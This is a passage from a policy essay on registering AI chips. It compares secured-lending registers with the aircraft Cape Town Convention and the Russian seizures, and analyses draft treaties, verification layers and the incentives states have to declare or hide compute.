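Even without a change in the law, a chip register could make these searches more useful by showing a chip's earlier owners, so that the buyer could look for loans under each of their names. This would help the dealer's customer, who might otherwise lose a server to A.

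To rank claims itself, the register would need a statute that replaced the usual filing. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-311* shows how this could work. State filing gives way to a federal law or treaty that sets its own requirements for a security interest to take priority over other creditors. It also gives way to state laws that record loans on certificates of title, as car titles do. A federal chip law would have to settle at least five points:

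1. A lender must record its claim against each chip's identifier, and this replaces the state filing.
2. Claims rank by the time of entry, with stated exceptions for purchase-money lenders and hosts' liens.
3. Buyers know whether they can rely on an entry that shows no loans.
4. Lenders with existing filings have a fixed period in which to transfer them.
5. Buyers and lenders can search the register.

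Congress could leave much of the second point to existing law. Section 9-311 treats compliance with the federal requirements as equivalent to filing, and Article 9 still governs whatever the federal law does not cover. The rules on purchase-money loans and possessory liens could therefore stay as they are.

Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-337* lets some car buyers and later lenders defeat an earlier claim that the certificate of title omitted. A similar rule for chips would make used ones easier to sell, but a lender could lose its claim to thousands of chips because of a clerical error. The law would need to provide a quick way to correct errors and a fund to compensate anyone harmed by them.

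New York's new digital rules provide a precedent for a transition period. They gave lenders a year, until 3 June 2027, before the last priority positions under the old law end. Chips would probably need a similar period, because a lender with a blanket filing would first have to find out which serial numbers the filing covered.

A single financing statement can cover 36,000 chips and their future replacements, whereas a register by serial number would need 36,000 entries. Someone would also have to update an entry each time the operator replaced a faulty chip. The chip register would already record each replacement, so it could move the lender's claim to the new chip automatically. A separate property register would need the same reports to do this.

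A regulator wants to keep chip owners and locations confidential, but a property register has to let outsiders find existing claims. One solution is to let anyone who has a chip's serial number check whether a lender has a claim to it, without seeing the owner's other chips or where they are. The regulator would keep the full record.

A legislature could go further and deny priority to loans secured by chips that the owner has not declared to the regulator. Banks would then refuse to lend until the borrower registered the chips, which would give cloud companies a strong reason to register. The rule would have no effect on a smuggler who paid in cash, and it could punish an honest lender for a borrower's omission. It would be fairer to let a lender register undeclared chips itself and keep its priority if it did so promptly.

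An American law would still not settle whose claim to the Tydal chips ranks first. Under Article 9, claims to equipment are generally ranked by the law of the place where it is located, and these chips will be in Norway. Their lenders would have to rely on Norwegian law unless countries agreed to recognise a common register, as many have for aircraft.

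## Governments that hold the chips

Russia joined the treaty behind the common aircraft register well before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. After the invasion, it stopped foreign leasing companies from recovering airliners they had leased to Russian airlines. This is the closest test so far of how well an international register works when a government sides with whoever possesses the goods.

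A government is the hardest chip holder to bind. A treaty binds it only if it consents, and most treaties let it withdraw. Its courts and police decide what happens to property on its territory, so it can override an owner's title or a lender's claim, and it can turn inspectors away. Law-abiding governments have such powers too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that the American constitution lets the government take private property, including chips, for public purposes if it pays compensation.

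### How the aircraft register ranks claims

The Cape Town Convention is a treaty on loans and leases for valuable equipment that moves between countries. Its text, in the Government of Canada's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*, lists aircraft and their engines, railway rolling stock, and space assets. Chips would have to be added to the list to be covered.

A lender or leasing company signs an agreement that identifies the aircraft. Either party can then register the claim in the International Registry with the other's written consent. Anyone can search this electronic database, which records when each entry arrived. A registered claim ranks ahead of any claim registered later or not at all.

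The lender that registers first has priority, even if it knew about an earlier unregistered loan. Suppose lender A lends against an aircraft in March and forgets to register. Lender B knows about A's loan, lends against the same aircraft in May and registers at once. B's claim has priority over A's. Each entry is for an individual aircraft, so the system is closer to a chip register than New York's system, which lists filings under the borrower's name.

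If an airline defaults, the leasing company can end the lease and take the aircraft back. If the airline agreed in advance, the company can also ask a court for a quick order to ground the aircraft or hand it over while the dispute continues. But the company must follow the procedures of the country where the aircraft is, so it depends on that country's government.

The convention also allows for the state's own claims. A government can declare that certain rights under its law, such as a claim for unpaid wages, rank ahead of registered ones. It can also keep its right to detain an aircraft over unpaid bills for public services. If a government confiscates an aircraft and pays compensation, the creditor that ranked first in the register has first claim to the money, but it cannot use its registration to make the government return the aircraft.

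### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

After the invasion, the leasing companies ended their leases and demanded the aircraft back. On 9 March 2022 the Russian government issued Resolution 311, which banned the export of aircraft and engines from the next day. Aviation News Online reports that the ban ran to the end of 2022 and that Russia later extended it to the end of 2025. Russia also allowed its airlines to enter foreign-owned aircraft in its national register. A leasing company could still rank ahead of every other creditor in the International Registry, but that priority did not exempt its aircraft from the export ban.

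The companies claimed on their insurance. The High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) decided a group of these cases in London, covering 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for more than $4.5 billion. These figures exclude separate claims by other owners and banks. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, one of the claimants in the trial, recovered three of its 22 aircraft.

The insurers disagreed about who had caused the loss. Those covering ordinary risks would have to pay if the Russian airlines had chosen to keep the aircraft for commercial reasons, while those covering war risks, which include confiscation and detention by a state, would have to pay if the government had caused the loss. The judge found that the export ban had caused the loss on 10 March 2022, so the war-risk insurers were liable.

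This distinction reduced the payout to AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, which claimed for 116 of the 147 aircraft. According to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026), AerCap sought roughly $2 billion under its broader cover but won just over $1 billion from its war-risk insurers. The war-risk cover applied because a government, rather than AerCap's customers, had kept the aircraft, and the policy limited payments under that cover to $1.2 billion.

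Settlements brought in more money. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports in *Russian aviation dispute* that Dubai Aerospace and another claimant, KDAC, settled before or during the trial, and that AerCap settled with two of its insurers, Swiss Re and HDI. Some leasing companies also settled with Russian insurers, and the war-risk insurer Chubb based part of its defence on such deals. AerCap had originally claimed $3.4 billion.

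The judgment may be overturned, because on 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed Chubb, Fidelis and Lloyd's to challenge it. The barristers' chambers 7KBW says the appeal will cover whether the leasing companies had suffered a "total loss". The High Court's *The Russian Aircraft Litigation* (2026) shows that separate claims under the airlines' own insurance were still before the court in May 2026.

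Some insurers wanted those separate claims heard in Russia because the contracts arguably required it. An English judge refused in 2024, finding that the claimants were very unlikely to get a fair trial there. The same doubt would apply to a creditor asking a Russian court to enforce its registered claim to an aircraft.

When the London court ruled in June 2025, most of the aircraft were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to 4 Pump Court (2025), another barristers' chambers. After more than three years, the owners had won a judgment for money but had not recovered these aircraft.

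### Why chips would be harder to recover

Aircraft give their owners some leverage that chips do not. An airliner that lands abroad comes within reach of another country's courts, and it needs certified parts to remain airworthy. If owners did not recover most of the aircraft even with this leverage, an owner of seized chips should expect to do worse. A data centre can serve its government for years without any chip crossing a border, and a large country can itself supply most of the electricity, cooling and repairs the centre needs.

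Chips age faster than aircraft, so a government that seized a cluster would soon want newer chips, which suppliers could refuse to sell. China has less to fear from this than Malaysia because it has a domestic supplier, Huawei.

Insurance would also solve less of the problem. If a government seized 36,000 H100s that cost $40,000 each, an owner who had insured them for their full price could recover $1.44 billion and repay its lenders. But the government would still have the cluster and could use it for a very large training run. The insurance payout would not help a regulator detect or prevent that run.

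### A treaty that begins with a declaration

The obvious alternative to a register of private claims is a treaty under which governments tell each other what chips are on their territory. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a much more detailed treaty. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

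Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that the United States and China would lead as the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would keep the chip register, review training runs and coordinate inspections. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its disputed status could keep it from signing. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

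The draft sets limits on both training runs and groups of chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, in one place or closely networked | Declared to the technical body and kept in a monitored facility |

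The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold, and training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 38 times as much computation as the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms get more out of the same computation each year.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed with eight-bit numbers, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared group of that size could therefore do small runs without approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

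Each government would have 120 days to find all the larger groups of chips on its territory and file a register of them. The entries would include the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The government would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

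Owners could keep legal title to their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras inside. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a monitored building and use them over a network, as cloud customers do.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with the paper's projected timetable. Governments would register groups above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest, down to 16, would take until the second year. A government could therefore miss the treaty's deadline without hiding any chips, but its rivals would have to decide whether to believe that.

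### What happens after a refusal

If one government suspected another, it could ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approved the request, the host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If inspectors could not tell what the chips at a declared site were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

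If a violation were proven, the council could demand more monitoring, require the government to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The parties would agree in advance not to retaliate against actions that followed the treaty's rules.

The voting rule undermines this procedure where it matters most. Challenge inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it, and the country under suspicion has no vote.

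Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for some of this, since each country would also investigate the other independently. A government convinced it had found a violation could act without the council's prior approval. But its remaining options would be sanctions or an attack on a nuclear-armed rival, and a threat to attack over a few thousand undeclared chips might not be credible. The threat would be more credible against a small country, which would also depend on treaty members for new chips.

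Military data centres create another gap. The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments would probably not sign without this exception, but it also gives a government that wants to break the rules a good reason to do so inside a military base.

A government could also leave the agreement, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its larger groups of chips from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A government that left to use those chips would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

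They mention several ways to make leaving harder, including chips that need licences from several countries. Another is putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips if their owner's government withdrew. However, the United States and China would both have to trust the host, and the aircraft case gives them a reason not to.

### Which checks survive without cooperation

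*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how rival states could check each other's use of chips. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. The table adds what each layer would require of the inspected country.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | What the country must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | Use of chips that both sides trust |
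| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Foreign-vetted devices on its cables |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements to compare with declared work | Sensors in its data centres and repeat runs on trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people involved | Safe ways for staff to report |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Access to the staff |
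| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Nothing |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The first three would need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. The other three could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

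If a government refused all cooperation, its rivals would have only their own intelligence and perhaps a few defectors to rely on. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification needs some participation from the country under inspection. But Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat refusal itself as a violation and as a sign of a more serious one, as nuclear inspectors do. Other governments could then respond to the refusal without first proving what was in the uninspected building.

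The two proposals also differ in scale. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. About 3,250 H100s running for 90 days reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the plan would suit a limit close to the EU's threshold. The same chips would reach the compute level banned in Scher and colleagues' draft in about nine days. Enforcing that ban would require checking far smaller groups of chips and much shorter periods of use.

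### Declare or hide

Declaring chips is risky even for an honest government, because rivals learn how much computing power the country has and where to attack if relations break down. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather chips into fewer buildings partly because the chips would then be easier to disable. A government that hides some of its chips avoids this exposure and can train models that its rivals have agreed not to train.

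In a simple example of the problem, two states, A and B, each choose whether to declare all their chips or hide some. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B declares | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **A declares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hides** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states would prefer that both declare, which is worth 3 to each, than that both hide, which is worth 1. But if B declares, A gets 4 by hiding and 3 by declaring. If B hides, A gets 1 by hiding and 0 by declaring. Hiding earns each state one extra point whatever the other does, so without inspections or penalties, both will hide.

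Inspections can deter a state from hiding chips if they are likely enough to find the chips and the penalty is large enough. Suppose a state gains 1 point by hiding chips and loses 4 points if caught. Hiding chips then leaves it worse off on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 25%, because at 25% the expected penalty (0.25 × 4) equals the 1 point gained. Satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a government would gain little by leaving one of those out of its declaration.

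If the chance of being caught is only 5%, as it might be for a small, well-hidden site, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points, five times the best outcome in the table. If a state had 20 such sites, its rival would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, assuming the chances were independent, but the government could blame a private owner for the site that was found. This is a strong argument for starting with the larger projects that Baker and colleagues have in mind. A limit of 16 H100s is worth writing into law for honest owners, but governments could not rely on each other's declarations at that scale.

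Penalties also need to allow for mistakes. A government that declares a million chips and undercounts by 1% has left out about 10,000. Those could be scattered among hundreds of companies that failed to report them, or they could be in one secret cluster. If they are H100s, such a cluster could perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A rival that sees only the discrepancy cannot tell which is true. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and honest errors of this size would add to that suspicion.

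The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the governments think a race would be. If both came to believe that a secret race could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner, hiding chips from an honest rival might be worth 2 points instead of 4. Each state would then prefer to declare its chips if it expected the other to do so (3 points against 2), but would still hide them if it expected the other to hide (1 against 0). Verification would be easier in this case because it would only have to reassure governments that already wanted the agreement to work.

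Baker and colleagues think a shock, such as a terrorist attack that used AI or a near miss, could bring about this change. They point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was yet worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Chinese and British proposals

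China's most recent proposal, made in October 2026, would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains that until a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance. The draft does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites or apps.

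This is a register of technology leaving China, and its entries go to the Chinese government. It does not cover the chips inside the country or give other governments the right to inspect them. It could make an international register harder to complete if Chinese companies needed permission to share technical details of their clusters with foreign inspectors.

Britain has proposed an international AI agreement that does not include a chip register. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in charge of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A government could meet these aims without reporting how many chips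 it has.

One step in Scher and colleagues' staged plan for their treaty would fit between such a compact and a full register. The United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware they run on and the locations and capacities of their data centres. They would also notify each other before very large training runs. Neither would have to admit inspectors or list individual chips, and each could check the other's largest sites by satellite.
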